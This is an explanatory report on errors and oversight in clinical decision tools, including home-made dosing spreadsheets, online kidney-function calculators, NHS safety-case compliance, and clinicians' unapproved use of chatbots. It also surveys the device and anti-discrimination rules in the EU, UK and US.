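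*UK national survey on nuclear medicine in-house clinical software* (Murray, Scuffham and colleagues, 2024) reports that about 65 percent of the departments that answered the 2023 survey relied on in-house programs with less support than they needed, for example because the people who wrote them had left.

Other clinicians use tools that someone else made. In Italy, 72 percent of the newborn units in *Medical error in neonatal units* (2026) used the same mobile app for prescribing, while doctors in 75 percent of units calculated doses by hand or with a calculator. Only 21 percent reported dedicated dosing software. Before apps were common, clinicians downloaded spreadsheets instead.

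### Three public spreadsheets

In June 2006, Croll and Butler tested three clinical spreadsheets that anyone could download (*Spreadsheets in Clinical Medicine*, 2007). One came from a website for nurse anaesthetists and calculated children's drug doses before, during and after an operation. The other two came from the Medical Algorithms Project, a website with thousands of such files. One estimated the risk of heart problems during non-cardiac surgery, and the other helped a doctor decide whether to assess an elderly patient for hidden depression. They used the UK tax authority's spreadsheet audit method and made more than 15 pages of notes.

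All three files had fixed numbers written into their formulas, long nested conditions, and no explanation of how they worked. The two from the Medical Algorithms Project warned users who left a box empty, but would have accepted a word where a number belonged. The children's spreadsheet would have calculated doses for a six-month-old baby even if the user had entered a height of six feet and a weight of 300 pounds.

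The spreadsheet's cells were locked with a password, but copying the whole sheet into a new one removed the lock. The units were also easy to misread, because the clonidine dose was labelled in micrograms per kilogram but the result appeared in a column headed "mg". At the labelled rate of 4 micrograms per kilogram, a 10 kg child needs 40 micrograms, which the column would show as 0.040. Anyone who took that number for micrograms would be wrong by a factor of a thousand.

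Croll and Butler also worried about what happens after somebody finds an error. Users pass spreadsheets to colleagues, so the author cannot know who has a copy and cannot recall them all as a manufacturer would recall a faulty product. A colleague's copy may include changes the author never saw but still carry the author's name.

Doctors were also building such tools from printed instructions. Croll and Butler describe a 2004 article in a paediatrics journal that listed the contents of 43 cells, 20 of them formulas, for readers to type into a blank sheet. The result estimated how likely a patient was to have a disease after a test. After telling readers to save their work, the article said, "The spreadsheet is now ready for use", and gave no advice on testing the spreadsheet. At the laboratory error rate of 3.9 percent per formula, a sheet with 20 formulas has a 55 percent chance of containing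 at least one error. At 1 percent, the chance is 18 percent. Copying a printed formula is probably easier than inventing one, so the lower figure may be closer.

Croll and Butler, who are spreadsheet specialists, wrote that they did not know enough medicine to say whether any of the three files contained a material clinical error. They could not judge whether the doses were appropriate or whether the files asked for the right information about the patient. Each file had formulas that fed into no other calculation, and they could not tell whether these were mistakes or optional extras. Their test found poor construction in three files out of thousands, and no evidence that a patient was harmed.

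Dobell, Herold and Buckley (2018), in *Spreadsheet Error Types and Their Prevalence in a Healthcare Context*, overstate this evidence. They say that Croll and Butler demonstrated significant errors in the three spreadsheets, which they expressly did not. Their own study is stronger evidence that health service spreadsheets are often wrong. They examined spreadsheets in Irish hospitals and found bottom-line errors in more than 90 percent. The average cell error rate was 13 percent, more than three times the laboratory average, perhaps because they combined and extended earlier lists of error types and so counted more things as errors. The spreadsheets that people thought had more impact also had more errors. But these files were for planning services, and the study does not show how often dosing spreadsheets are wrong.

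A research spreadsheet has affected the treatment of patients. *Reproducible Data Analysis With R in Laboratory Hematology* (2026) describes how researchers at Duke University reported in the mid-2000s that patterns of gene activity could predict which chemotherapy would work best against a patient's tumour, and began clinical trials to test this. Two statisticians, Keith Baggerly and Kevin Coombes, reconstructed the analysis from the raw data and found several errors. One was probably a shifted row in a spreadsheet, which matched gene names to the wrong measurements. Another was that the labels for patients who responded to treatment and those who did not had been swapped. The trials eventually stopped, and journals retracted several papers.

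### The atropine formula

Croll and Butler printed one formula from the children's anaesthesia spreadsheet in full. It calculates a dose in milligrams of atropine, a drug that anaesthetists can give to stop the heart from slowing too much. The original repeats the weight and the 0.02 three times, inside two nested conditions, but this shorter version gives the same results:

=MIN(0.6, MAX(0.1, E19\*0.02))

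Cell E19 holds the child's weight in kilograms. The formula multiplies the weight by 0.02 to get the dose in milligrams, with a minimum of 0.1 mg and a maximum of 0.6 mg. A 10 kg child gets 0.2 mg.

The paper places the formula in cell L7. That row is for atropine injected into a vein and is labelled 0.01 mg per kilogram. At that rate, the same child should get 0.1 mg, half as much as the formula gives. The table compares the formula with the labelled rate, using the same upper and lower limits for both.

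| Child's weight | Dose by the formula | Dose by the label |
|---|---|---|
| 4 kg | 0.1 mg | 0.1 mg |
| 10 kg | 0.2 mg | 0.1 mg |
| 30 kg | 0.6 mg | 0.3 mg |
| 60 kg | 0.6 mg | 0.6 mg |

Croll and Butler probably copied this formula from L6, the cell above, and wrote down the wrong cell reference. Row 6 is for atropine injected into a muscle and is labelled 0.02 mg per kilogram. Croll and Butler remark that the 0.02 in the formula repeats the number in the label, which is true only of row 6. If L7 really contained this formula, the spreadsheet doubled the labelled dose for every child between 10 and 30 kg.

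Nobody can settle this from the printed page, and a nurse using the spreadsheet would have had the same difficulty. The grid shows the label and the dose, but the number the formula multiplies by appears only when somebody selects the cell. Even then, the label and the formula can disagree, because changing one does not change the other. Croll and Butler, two experienced auditors, printed the formula close to a label that contradicts it and did not comment on the difference.

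The limits make the mismatch harder to catch by testing. Someone who tried the spreadsheet on a 4 kg newborn and a 60 kg teenager would get the labelled dose both times. The limits also hide a missing weight. In the part of the spreadsheet that the paper reproduces, every other drug has a dose of zero, presumably because nobody had entered a weight, but both atropine rows show 0.10 mg. When the weight is missing, the formula multiplies zero by 0.02 and returns the minimum dose because the result is less than 0.1.

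Croll and Butler recommend keeping such numbers in their own cells, where a reader can see them and every formula can refer to them. If the label and the formula both took the rate for intravenous injection from one cell, they could not disagree. The rate might still be wrong, but a pharmacist could check it without opening a formula.

### When the arithmetic is right

Web calculators have largely replaced downloadable spreadsheets, and people with clinical knowledge have tested some of them. Seiberth, Terstegen and colleagues (2020), in *Accuracy of freely available online GFR calculators using the CKD-EPI equation*, examined 47 free calculators that estimate how well the kidneys filter blood. Doctors use this estimate to detect kidney disease and adjust doses of some drugs. Two members of the team separately entered the equation into Excel and compared their answers, then tested each calculator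 with data for five invented patients.

Eight of the 47 calculators were faulty, and their wrong results ranged from 59 to 147 percent of the correct value. Some errors were small, but two calculators got a conversion backwards. The standard equation gives a result for a body with a surface area of 1.73 square metres. To adjust it for a particular patient, a calculator should multiply by the patient's surface area and divide by 1.73. These two did the opposite, so for one invented patient, smaller than the standard body, the result rose from 42.7 to 51.6 when it should have fallen to 35.2. This made the patient's kidneys seem healthier than they were, which could lead a doctor to prescribe a drug that the patient should not have.

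Both of these calculators were German, and Seiberth and colleagues suspect that one was copied from the other. A doctor who compared them would have found that they agreed. Most of the 47 websites had disclaimers that their calculators were not for clinical use or were only for education, but Seiberth and colleagues expect clinicians and patients to use them anyway.

A tester can find errors like these by comparing the result with a known answer. *From correct arithmetic to clinical safety* (Ahmed, 2026) describes an error that this test would miss. Ahmed, at Amoud University in Somalia, built a browser-based calculator for children's fluids as a research prototype. Part of it covers diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes that leaves children dehydrated. Doctors estimate how much fluid the child has lost and replace it slowly, but they may first give some fluid quickly,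 which is called a bolus.

The calculator subtracted any bolus from the amount still to be replaced. As Ahmed reads the British guideline, this is right for the routine first bolus but wrong for boluses that treat shock, a dangerous failure of the circulation. Suppose a child of 20 kg has lost 1,000 mL:

| Reason for the bolus | Bolus given | Left to replace by the guideline | Left to replace by the calculator |
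|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 200 mL | 800 mL | 800 mL |
| Shock | 400 mL | 1,000 mL | 600 mL |

In the second case the calculator correctly subtracts 400 from 1,000, but the child gets 400 mL too little. Ahmed had written automatic tests, but they contained the same misreading as the calculator, so they could not detect it. Ahmed found the mistake by checking the calculator's logic against the whole guideline, which takes clinical knowledge. Croll and Butler could not have found this sort of error in the anaesthesia spreadsheet, however carefully they audited it.

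Ahmed proposes three kinds of check for tools like this. First, testers should try values on either side of every threshold, and someone other than the author should review the code. Second, at least two clinicians who did not build the tool should compare it with a dated version of the guideline, including its exceptions. Third, typical users should try it on simulated cases, to see what happens when someone enters a weight in pounds or forgets to tick the box for a malnourished child, who needs less fluid.

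The paper does not include a trial of its proposal. Nobody has independently checked Ahmed's reading of the guideline, and the calculator cites a different, international one. Ahmed had not corrected the error when the paper appeared in November 2026, and says that nobody should use the calculator to treat patients. Even a corrected version may not reach everyone, because a browser can keep an old copy for use offline. This is Croll and Butler's recall problem again, and Ahmed suggests putting a version date on every result and a warning on out-of-date copies.

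### Spreadsheets in radiotherapy

In late 2012, Salomons and Kelly sent a survey to 419 people, nearly all of them medical physicists in Canada, and received 46 usable replies (11 percent). They averaged the answers from each site so that large hospitals did not dominate. Staff at 93 percent of the sites used spreadsheets that they or their colleagues had made. The share across all radiotherapy centres may be lower, because people who write their own software were probably more likely to answer.

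Physicists used most of this software for checks. At 82 percent of sites they used it to check treatment machines, and at 78 percent to check dose calculations. At 18 percent of sites they used it to plan or deliver doses. Salomons and Kelly argue that an error in a checking tool cannot directly harm a patient. It can do so indirectly if the tool passes a faulty machine or raises so many false alarms that people ignore it.

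Salomons and Kelly also asked about safeguards. They found that 83 percent of sites locked spreadsheet cells and 93 percent kept copies of older versions, but only 30 percent kept their test data and results. Seven percent of sites had written guidelines for making and using such software, 2 percent had a strict policy, and 35 percent left the matter to the software's author. Cardan and colleagues later misquoted the 7 percent of sites as 7 percent of tools.

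Cardan and colleagues, at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, proposed a score for deciding which tools need the most checking. A clinic rates each tool from 1 to 10 on the share of patients it affects, how directly it influences treatment, and its complexity, then multiplies the three ratings. For spreadsheets, complexity depends on the number of calculated cells, and any macro brings a rating of 9 or 10. The children's anaesthesia spreadsheet would score 9 or 10 for patients, because many hospitals could use it, and 6 to 8 for influence. If it has more than 25 calculated cells, it would score 6 to 8 for complexity, for a total of 324 to 640 out of 1,000.

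Multiplying the scores can mislead, as adding Wesleyan's two scores could. A sheet with five calculated cells that sets the dose for every patient in a clinic might score 8 × 8 × 1 = 64, while a macro that only prepares every patient's data for research might score 8 × 2 × 10 = 160. Cardan and colleagues partly deal with this by telling clinics to consider a tool's influence on treatment as well as its total score.

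Their rules for spreadsheets come from experience. Clinical users "will not hesitate to unlock cells to fix a perceived problem", so the lock needs a password. Staff should start each patient from a read-only template, because a copy of the last patient's file may still contain that patient's data. Someone other than the author should review any tool that affects treatment, and the clinic should formally test it before use and record the results.

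A reliable way to check a spreadsheet is to build the same calculation a second time and compare the results. *Automated algorithm for calculation of setup corrections and planning target volume margins* (2021) compared a program with an Excel sheet, both of which calculated how far patients had been out of position and how wide a safety margin to leave around the tumour. The results differed because of a mistake in a formula and another in the data typed into Excel.

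The radiation oncology department at Duke University requires checks on any in-house software that could influence a clinical decision, from AI planning tools to spreadsheet formulas. *Quality Management for Radiation Oncology In-House Software Products* (Yoo, Antoine and colleagues, 2025) describes the programme. A reviewer who did not write the tool reads the code, other staff test it on typical and unusual cases, and the department keeps a manual, a list of versions and a log. In the first tool to go through the programme, the reviewer found a missing item and a typing error. Later tests showed that the tool failed on some treatment plans, and the department recorded this in the user manual and left the repair for a future version. Yoo and colleagues do not report whether errors in patient care became rarer.

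### From downloads to a database

The Medical Algorithms Project, which supplied two of Croll and Butler's three files, has since changed how it distributes its tools. John Svirbely, a doctor, and Sriram Iyengar, a health informatics researcher, founded it because medical journals contained many useful scores and formulas that few clinicians had time to find. *The Medical Algorithms Project* (Iyengar and Svirbely, 2009) explains that the founders chose Excel because most clinicians already had it and knew how to use it, and because it required no programming. The site opened in 1998 with about 860 spreadsheets. By March 2009 it had more than 13,500, and about 106,900 people had registered to use them.

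Because they feared liability, the founders approved the spreadsheets only for teaching and research, and said that using them for patient care would require validation to medical device standards. But computers in the US veterans' health system linked directly to the collection. Under Liu and colleagues' definition, a spreadsheet became a decision tool as soon as a doctor there entered a real patient's details. Iyengar and Svirbely also mention occasional corrections to formulas and the risk that someone would use a tool designed for children on an adult.

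By 2018 the Medical Algorithms Company, as it had become, no longer offered spreadsheets for download. Thorne, who lists the company as one of two affiliations, writes that it considered them too vulnerable to error, piracy and misinterpretation. Its 24,000 tools now run in a central database, which checks what users enter. Users reach the tools through a website, a phone app or a direct link from their own organisation's software.

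Spreadsheets remain part of the production process. A clinical expert picks a published method, and staff summarise it as a guideline and build a prototype in Excel. A clinical expert then does another review, and the prototype is tested on every path through the calculation and on extreme values. If it passes, a programmer writes the database version, and the clinical team checks that against both the guideline and the prototype. If that check fails, the work starts again from the guideline.

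A central database largely solves the recall problem, because correcting one copy corrects the tool for everyone who uses it online. Users cannot overwrite a formula or pass on an altered version, but they also cannot adapt a tool to local practice, which the founders had thought an advantage of spreadsheets. The database cannot stop a doctor from choosing the wrong tool for the patient. And if the clinical expert misreads the original paper, the guideline, the prototype and the database may all contain the same error, as Ahmed's calculator and its tests did.

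### Thorne's survey

Thorne surveyed the site's users to learn who they were and how they checked their results. Invitations appeared on the home page and in a weekly email, and 150 people answered over about four months, when the site had around 40,000 registered users. Of these respondents, 78 percent were doctors, nurses, medical students or other healthcare professionals, and 56 percent used the site at least once a week. Among respondents who worked in a hospital or medical practice, 63 percent used the calculators for day-to-day decisions.

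| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| How do you validate the results? | Against published literature 44%, accept them as correct 28%, with colleagues 18%, with a superior 6% |
| What standards does your organisation set for using these tools? | None 66%, informal and unwritten 16%, basic written 14%, detailed written 5% |
| How important are the tools to your organisation? | Unimportant 26%, moderately important 40%, very important 17%, critical 3% |

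The 28 percent who accepted the results may have been reasonable to do so, although Thorne calls it risky. The company had already tested its tools, and a doctor may not need to check the literature every time a calculator works out a body mass index. The figure would be more worrying if it applied to the tools that Seiberth and colleagues found to be faulty.

Thorne inferred from the 66 percent that organisations did not know their clinicians used such tools, and compared this with Panko and Port's account of corporate spreadsheets, writing that "perhaps CDSS will become the dark matter of clinical computing". CDSS stands for clinical decision support systems, the usual name for decision tools in software.

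The survey cannot support that inference. Respondents chose to take part, and weekly visitors to a calculator website are more likely to answer its questions than people who tried it once. The 150 replies came from 37 countries, so no single health service is well represented. Respondents also reported only the standards they had heard of. In one study of office workers, most of those who broke their organisation's IT rules did not know they were doing so, and some clinicians may also be unaware of a hospital policy on calculators.

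Even if the 66 percent figure is accurate, it would measure whether rules exist, not whether managers know about the tools. A head of department may watch colleagues use a calculator on their phones every day and see no need to write a policy about it. The Canadian radiotherapy centres were probably in this position. Only 9 percent had written guidelines or a strict policy for in-house software, but staff outside the physics department used it at more than half of the centres. Thorne did not ask respondents whether their managers knew, and did not survey any managers. Testing the suggestion would require asking both managers and clinicians at a hospital which tools the clinicians rely on, then comparing their answers.

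## Whether health services know which tools their clinicians use

Thorne's comparison of clinical decision tools with dark matter is easier to test as three separate claims: health services use more tools than they have on any list, many of these tools are untested, and clinicians conceal their tools or do not think to report them. The best evidence on the first two claims comes from the National Health Service (NHS) in England, and the best on the third comes from surveys of doctors who use AI.

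### Two safety cases for every system

English law requires two clinical safety cases for a health IT system. Each is a documented argument, with evidence, that the system is acceptably safe. Under the NHS Data Coordination Board's standard DCB0129, the maker identifies what could go wrong with the product and reduces the risks. Under DCB0160, the organisation using the product does the same for its own circumstances.

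If two hospitals buy the same electronic prescribing system, the maker writes one safety case for both. Each hospital then writes its own, because one may connect the system to a pharmacy robot and the other may run it on wards where the network often fails. A clinical safety officer, a clinician trained in digital safety, must carry out the assessment.

The standards apply to any product that provides electronic information for health or social care. Later NHS guidance narrowed this to products that influence patients' care in real time or near real time. A spreadsheet that calculates a child's dose seems to meet both definitions. A hospital that built its own would be both maker and user, so it would presumably need both safety cases.

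No central body checks whether organisations comply with the clinical safety standards. For *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards*, Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues (2025) therefore sent freedom-of-information requests to 239 NHS organisations in early 2025, asking how many digital health technologies each one used and how many of those had each type of safety case. The organisations were 187 trusts that run hospital, mental health or community services, 10 ambulance trusts, and 42 integrated care boards, which plan and pay for local services.

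By June 2025, 204 organisations had replied, and the 178 that gave a total reported 14,747 deployments between them. A product that five trusts use counts as five deployments, because each trust needs its own safety case for it.

| | Provider trusts | Ambulance trusts | Integrated care boards | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organisations that gave a total | 134 | 9 | 35 | 178 |
| Deployments | 14,345 | 117 | 285 | 14,747 |
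| Median per organisation | 49 | 13 | 3 | 27.5 |
| Range | 3–1,115 | 4–26 | 0–91 | 0–1,115 |
| Share with both safety cases | 16.7% | 30.8% | 39.8% | 17.3% |
| Share with neither | 71.3% | 53.8% | 15.6% | 70.1% |

The percentages in the last two rows are based on fewer organisations than the totals. For example, the 70.1 percent is 5,982 of the 8,536 deployments at the 143 organisations that answered every question. Oskrochi and colleagues conclude that more than 10,000 deployments lack documented assurance, but this assumes that the remaining deployments lack it at a similar rate.

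### More tools than anyone has listed

The totals differ too much to reflect only how many tools each organisation uses. Three provider trusts reported three technologies each, while another reported 1,115. A trust that runs hospitals would struggle with only three, since it needs software for at least patients' notes, prescriptions, blood tests and scans.

The written replies suggest that organisations counted different things. One counted only its "five core EPR systems" (electronic patient records). Another said it usually used the term "health IT" only for systems that directly manage clinical care, which is narrower than the legal definition. Ten organisations gave approximate totals such as "more than 100", which the researchers recorded as 101.

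Twenty-five organisations replied without giving any figures. Some said they did not hold the information. Others refused because they said it would take too long to collect, partly because there was "no central register for clinical systems". The researchers challenged 36 refusals and got full answers from six organisations and partial answers from seven.

The true number of tools is almost certainly higher than 14,747, even in the organisations that replied, because an organisation can report only the tools it knows about. The study could not have counted a dosing spreadsheet on a consultant's laptop if the organisation did not know it existed. It also left out general practice and social care.

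This supports the claim that health services use more tools than they have listed, but showing how many more would require a second, independent search of the same hospitals. The organisations without a register also differ from the businesses that Panko and Port had in mind, because their IT departments probably bought, installed and still maintain much of the unlisted software. The organisations could find that software by checking their own contracts and servers.

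### What a missing safety case means

The figure of 70.1 percent is the share of tools for which the organisation reported neither safety case, not the share that nobody has tested. Oskrochi and colleagues sometimes write that nobody had carried out a risk assessment on these tools, but some organisations may not have kept the paperwork. One replied that suppliers should provide the DCB0129 safety case by default, but that it did not record whether they had.

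Other replies suggest that organisations had not done the work. One organisation had started its clinical safety process only in 2022 and applied it only to new systems and upgrades. Another reviewed old systems only after a serious incident or when someone developed them further.

People who work in clinical safety disagree about how much risk these older systems pose. In October 2024 a council of clinical safety officers argued that systems that had run for many years without trouble probably posed less risk. This is plausible, because users tend to notice and report faults that stop their work. Oskrochi and colleagues reply that some faults in health systems have gone undetected for years. For example, a failure in the national breast screening system lasted from 2009 to 2018 and affected 122,000 women. Years of use without trouble are therefore better evidence against obvious faults than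 against errors that give plausible results.

A safety case is also weak evidence that a tool gives correct answers. Oskrochi and colleagues did not assess the quality of the reported safety cases, and they describe some that were lightly edited templates or copied from another organisation. Clinical safety officers typically receive only 9 to 12 hours of training. Even a good safety case is mainly an argument about hazards, and a hospital might describe the danger of a wrong dose well without checking every formula.

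The evidence therefore supports only the claim that most of the tools these organisations counted lack the safety documents the law requires. The count probably includes few home-made tools, so it is weak evidence about them. The closest evidence on those is the Canadian radiotherapy survey, in which most sites did not keep their test results.

Thirteen organisations reported both safety cases for everything they used. Eight were integrated care boards, which typically have very few systems, and none of the thirteen had more than 50 tools. More than half of the organisations that replied had 50 or fewer, so full compliance looks achievable for many of them. Nobody has shown how a trust with several hundred tools could achieve it.

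### A recognised calculator that was wrong for seven years

QRISK2 is a calculator that estimates a person's chance of having a heart attack or stroke in the next ten years. General practitioners (GPs) in England used it to help decide which patients to offer preventive drugs such as statins. It was well known, and many practices had it in their official record software.

Between 2009 and 2016, the version supplied by the software company TPP gave some patients the wrong score. Oskrochi and colleagues attribute this to code-mapping errors and put the number of people affected at 260,000 to 270,000. Medical records store diagnoses and habits as codes, which the software has to translate into the inputs that a calculator expects. If the records contain several codes for smoking and the translation leaves one out, the calculator treats some smokers as non-smokers and gives them the wrong score,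 even though its equation works correctly.

Checking the equation would not have revealed such a fault. The errors persisted for seven years even though the health service knew that its doctors relied on QRISK2, so listing a tool does not ensure that it works correctly.

Knowing about the tool did help once somebody found the error. The scores were in practices' official records, so clinicians could review the patients who had received wrong ones over seven years. If a faulty spreadsheet had spread between colleagues by email, nobody could have listed the patients it affected. An inventory may therefore do more to limit the harm from errors than to prevent them.

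### Doctors who use chatbots

Researchers have counted doctors' use of AI most carefully in general practice, which the NHS study left out. In *General practitioners' adoption of generative artificial intelligence in clinical practice*, Blease, Hagström and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,005 GPs across the UK in January 2025. They recruited the GPs through Doctors.net.uk, a professional network that verifies its members, and gave each a £7.50 voucher.

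A quarter of the GPs (249) had used generative AI in clinical practice, up from 20 percent in a similar survey a year earlier. Of these, 71 percent had used ChatGPT, and 18 percent had used Heidi Health, a tool that writes up consultations. The most common task was writing notes after appointments (35 percent of users), but 27 percent of users had asked for possible diagnoses and 24 percent for treatment options, or about 7 and 6 percent of all GPs surveyed.

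Eleven percent of the GPs said their employer had encouraged them to use generative AI, and 85 percent said it had not. Three percent said their employer had prohibited its use, and 91 percent said it had not. In their discussion, Blease and colleagues say that 85 percent had an employer who had done neither, but the answers to the two questions show only that this share was between 75 and 85 percent. Ninety-five percent had received no training in these tools from their employer.

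*General practitioners' opinions of generative artificial intelligence in the UK* (Kharko, Garcia Sanchez and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper on the same survey, infers from the lack of encouragement that much of this use happens informally and without oversight, and notes that some people call it "undercover use". But an employer may know about something it has not encouraged, and the survey had no question about whether employers knew. Forty-four percent of the respondents were also partners, who own a share of their practice and belong to its management, so their use of ChatGPT is not hidden from management in the usual sense.

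GPs whose employer had banned AI were more likely to use it than those whose employer had not. Only 35 GPs reported a ban, and as with bans in other workplaces, the employers may have introduced it because staff were already using AI.

*Shadow AI in Swedish Health Care* (Petersson, Irgang and colleagues, 2026) analysed written answers that 357 physicians gave between December 2023 and January 2024. Many described using AI tools their employer had not approved. The questions were about AI in general, and the researchers noticed this pattern only while sorting the answers. They then started the sorting again with it in mind. The survey was open only to physicians who already used AI at work, so it does not show how common unapproved use is.

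Most of these physicians used ChatGPT through personal accounts on their own devices. Some consulted it as they would a colleague about a rare condition or a difficult set of symptoms. One entered the details of complex radiology reports and asked for a letter that the patient could understand. Several had made their own tools. "I have programmed tools myself, mostly via ChatGPT," one wrote, adding that they gave quick information before a decision. This is some of the most direct evidence that clinicians now build decision tools with AI, although it comes from a few people.

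The physicians reported this in an anonymous survey, which suggests they were not ashamed of it but does not show what they told their managers. An earlier survey that Blease and colleagues cite suggests that co-workers often knew about such use. In November 2023, 22 percent of 938 British public sector professionals, about a quarter of them NHS staff, said they used generative AI, while 45 percent knew of colleagues who did.

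These studies give stronger evidence that clinicians leave their tools unreported than that they hide them. A few of the Swiss doctors and nurses who used unauthorised tools did so discreetly, which is some evidence of concealment. But a GP whose employer has no position on AI has no obvious reason to report using it, and a doctor in a trust without a register has nowhere to report a home-made calculator.

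Petersson and colleagues explain why a ban may not change this. Doctors have wide discretion over diagnosis and treatment, and a doctor who thinks a tool helps the patient may feel that professional duty outweighs an IT rule. The doctor also benefits immediately, while the legal and security risks fall largely on the hospital and may take years to appear. The researchers recommend that hospitals offer supervised ways to try out AI, though their data cannot show whether this would work.

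All these surveys date from January 2025 or earlier. Chatbots have improved and spread since then, so the share of doctors who use them is probably higher now.

### No formula to inspect

A chatbot is harder to list and test than a spreadsheet. A spreadsheet that calculates a phenytoin dose always gives the same answer for the same weight, and anyone who doubts it can read the formula in the cell.

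Unlike a spreadsheet, a chatbot has no cells to inspect. Its language model builds an answer piece by piece, assigning a probability to every possible next piece, and the software usually picks one of the more likely ones with some randomness. The same question can therefore get different answers, and a small change in wording can also change the answer. A doctor can ask the chatbot to explain its reasoning, but the chatbot generates the explanation the same way, so it may not describe how the chatbot arrived at the answer.

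Testing a chatbot proves less than testing a spreadsheet. A spreadsheet that gives the right dose for a 13 kg child today will do so tomorrow unless somebody changes it. If a chatbot answers a dosing question wrongly one time in twenty, a tester who asks ten times has a 60 percent chance of seeing only right answers. The tester would have to ask 59 times to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one wrong answer. Even then, the test covers only one wording of one question, and the supplier may replace the model the following month.

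Chatbot use is also harder for a hospital to detect. A scan of the file server can reveal a spreadsheet, but a conversation on a doctor's own phone leaves no file there. Even if the hospital lists ChatGPT among its tools, the entry does not show whether doctors use it to reword letters or to choose drugs, just as an entry for Excel does not show what staff use spreadsheets for.

When a doctor uses a chatbot to write a script or spreadsheet, the result is an ordinary file that other people can read, test and put on a list. If the file does its own calculations, it also gives the same answer each time for the same inputs. For a calculation that a ward will repeat, it is safer to ask a chatbot to build a tool, and test that tool before using it, than to ask the chatbot to calculate each dose.

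### Device rules for tools made in-house

Petersson and colleagues call the Swedish physicians' use of ChatGPT unauthorised because the physicians' employers had not approved the tool and it had not passed the assessment that EU law requires for medical devices. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software intended for diagnosis, prediction, monitoring or treatment is a medical device. According to Kharko and colleagues, UK law similarly requires device certification for generative AI intended for medical purposes.

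Both rules depend on a tool's intended purpose, which in device law mainly means the purpose its maker states. Liu and colleagues instead defined a decision tool by what the doctor does with it. A general-purpose chatbot can therefore be a decision tool in practice even if its maker has never offered it as a medical device.

Article 5(5) of the EU's 2017 medical device regulation exempts tools that a hospital makes for itself from most requirements if the hospital meets certain conditions. It must make and use the device under a quality management system and must not pass it to another legal entity. It must also explain why no equivalent product on the market would meet its patients' needs, and publish a declaration about the device. A hospital cannot meet these conditions for a tool it does not know about, so the exemption does not cover a dose calculator that a doctor builds without telling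 the hospital.

In Great Britain, the Medical Devices Regulations 2002 mainly cover devices that a maker supplies to others. The regulator has generally treated devices that a hospital makes and uses only for its own patients as outside the regulations. In England, the two NHS safety standards still apply, and they may be the main legal check on a home-made calculator.

In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed some decision software for health professionals from the legal definition of a medical device. One condition is that the professional can independently review the basis for the software's recommendations. A small spreadsheet with readable formulas could meet this condition more easily than a chatbot. Federal rules also exempt licensed practitioners from registering devices they make solely for their own practice. A clinician can therefore use such a tool without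 the US regulator knowing that it exists.

### The American duty to look for tools

American anti-discrimination law comes closer to requiring health services to find out which tools their clinicians use. The federal regulation *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (eCFR, 2024) prohibits hospitals, doctors, insurers and others that receive money from the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) from discriminating through "patient care decision support tools" (45 CFR 92.210). They must also make "reasonable efforts" to identify the tools that use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one.

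The definition includes any automated or non-automated tool that supports a clinical decision. The government's explanation of the rule in the Federal Register (2024) lists calculators, formulas and paper flowcharts as well as AI. The definition excludes tools used for purposes such as billing, scheduling and staffing when they do not affect clinical decisions.

One of its examples is an older method of estimating kidney function, which adjusted the result upwards for Black patients. Suppose the adjustment adds 16 percent, and a clinic refers patients to a specialist when the result falls below 30. A non-Black patient with a result of 27 is referred, but a Black patient with the same blood test, age and sex gets a result of 31 and is not.

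Hospitals and developers objected that they could not examine every algorithm they used and rarely knew how a supplier had built one. The government kept the duty but limited it. A hospital does not have to look for tools whose inputs measure race or age only indirectly, as a postcode might. It does not have to obtain a developer's data, but if it has reason to suspect a problem, it should ask the developer or consult public sources. Patients' advocates wanted hospitals to tell patients which tools they used. The government called this good practice but did not require it, because hospitals often change their tools and informing patients would cost money.

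Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions* (2024), a law firm's summary, explains that regulators judge each complaint individually. They may consider the organisation's size, whether it used the tool as the developer intended, what the developer told the organisation about the tool, and whether the organisation has a process for evaluating tools. A doctor's home-made calculator would do badly on most of these points if the hospital did not know it existed.

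Even full compliance would not produce a complete list of tools. A hospital could ignore a spreadsheet that calculates a phenytoin dose from a child's weight, because the calculation uses none of the six characteristics. The duty also concerns unfairness rather than accuracy in general, so a formula that doubled every patient's dose regardless of race, sex or age would not necessarily breach it. The regulation requires organisations to identify tools but does not expressly require them to keep a register.

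The duties to identify tools and reduce risks took effect on 1 May 2025. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the wider regulation that dealt with gender identity but left the section on decision tools in place. HHS confirmed in the Federal Register (2026) that the other provisions "remain in force". The online code still contained the section in July 2026, and no later change appears to have removed it, so hospitals still have these duties in December 2026.

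It is less clear that anybody is enforcing it. The civil rights office at HHS has acted on decision tools before. During the Covid-19 pandemic, its work led six states to revise rules for rationing hospital care that critics said disadvantaged disabled and older people. But by spring 2025 the American College of Radiology was warning its members that HHS's intentions had become harder to read, because the department had changed its priorities, reorganised and taken down online guidance. None of the press releases HHS lists for the office from mid-March to mid-May 2026 was about decision tools. They covered matters such as ransomware, religious conscience, disability law and accessible websites.

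In July 2026 HHS also ended "disparate-impact" liability under Title VI, the law against discrimination by race, colour or national origin in federally funded programmes. This liability covered practices that harm one group more than another, even unintentionally. The office will still use statistical differences as evidence, but only of intentional discrimination. LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* notes that the change is limited to Title VI, so it does not repeal the section on decision tools.

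The change could still weaken that section, because the office uses Title VI procedures to enforce it. An equation that explicitly adjusts for race might still count as intentional discrimination, since it treats patients differently. A tool that disadvantages Black patients through some other input would be much harder to challenge. Hospitals therefore have a legal reason to look for some of their decision tools, but there is little sign that anyone will check whether they have.
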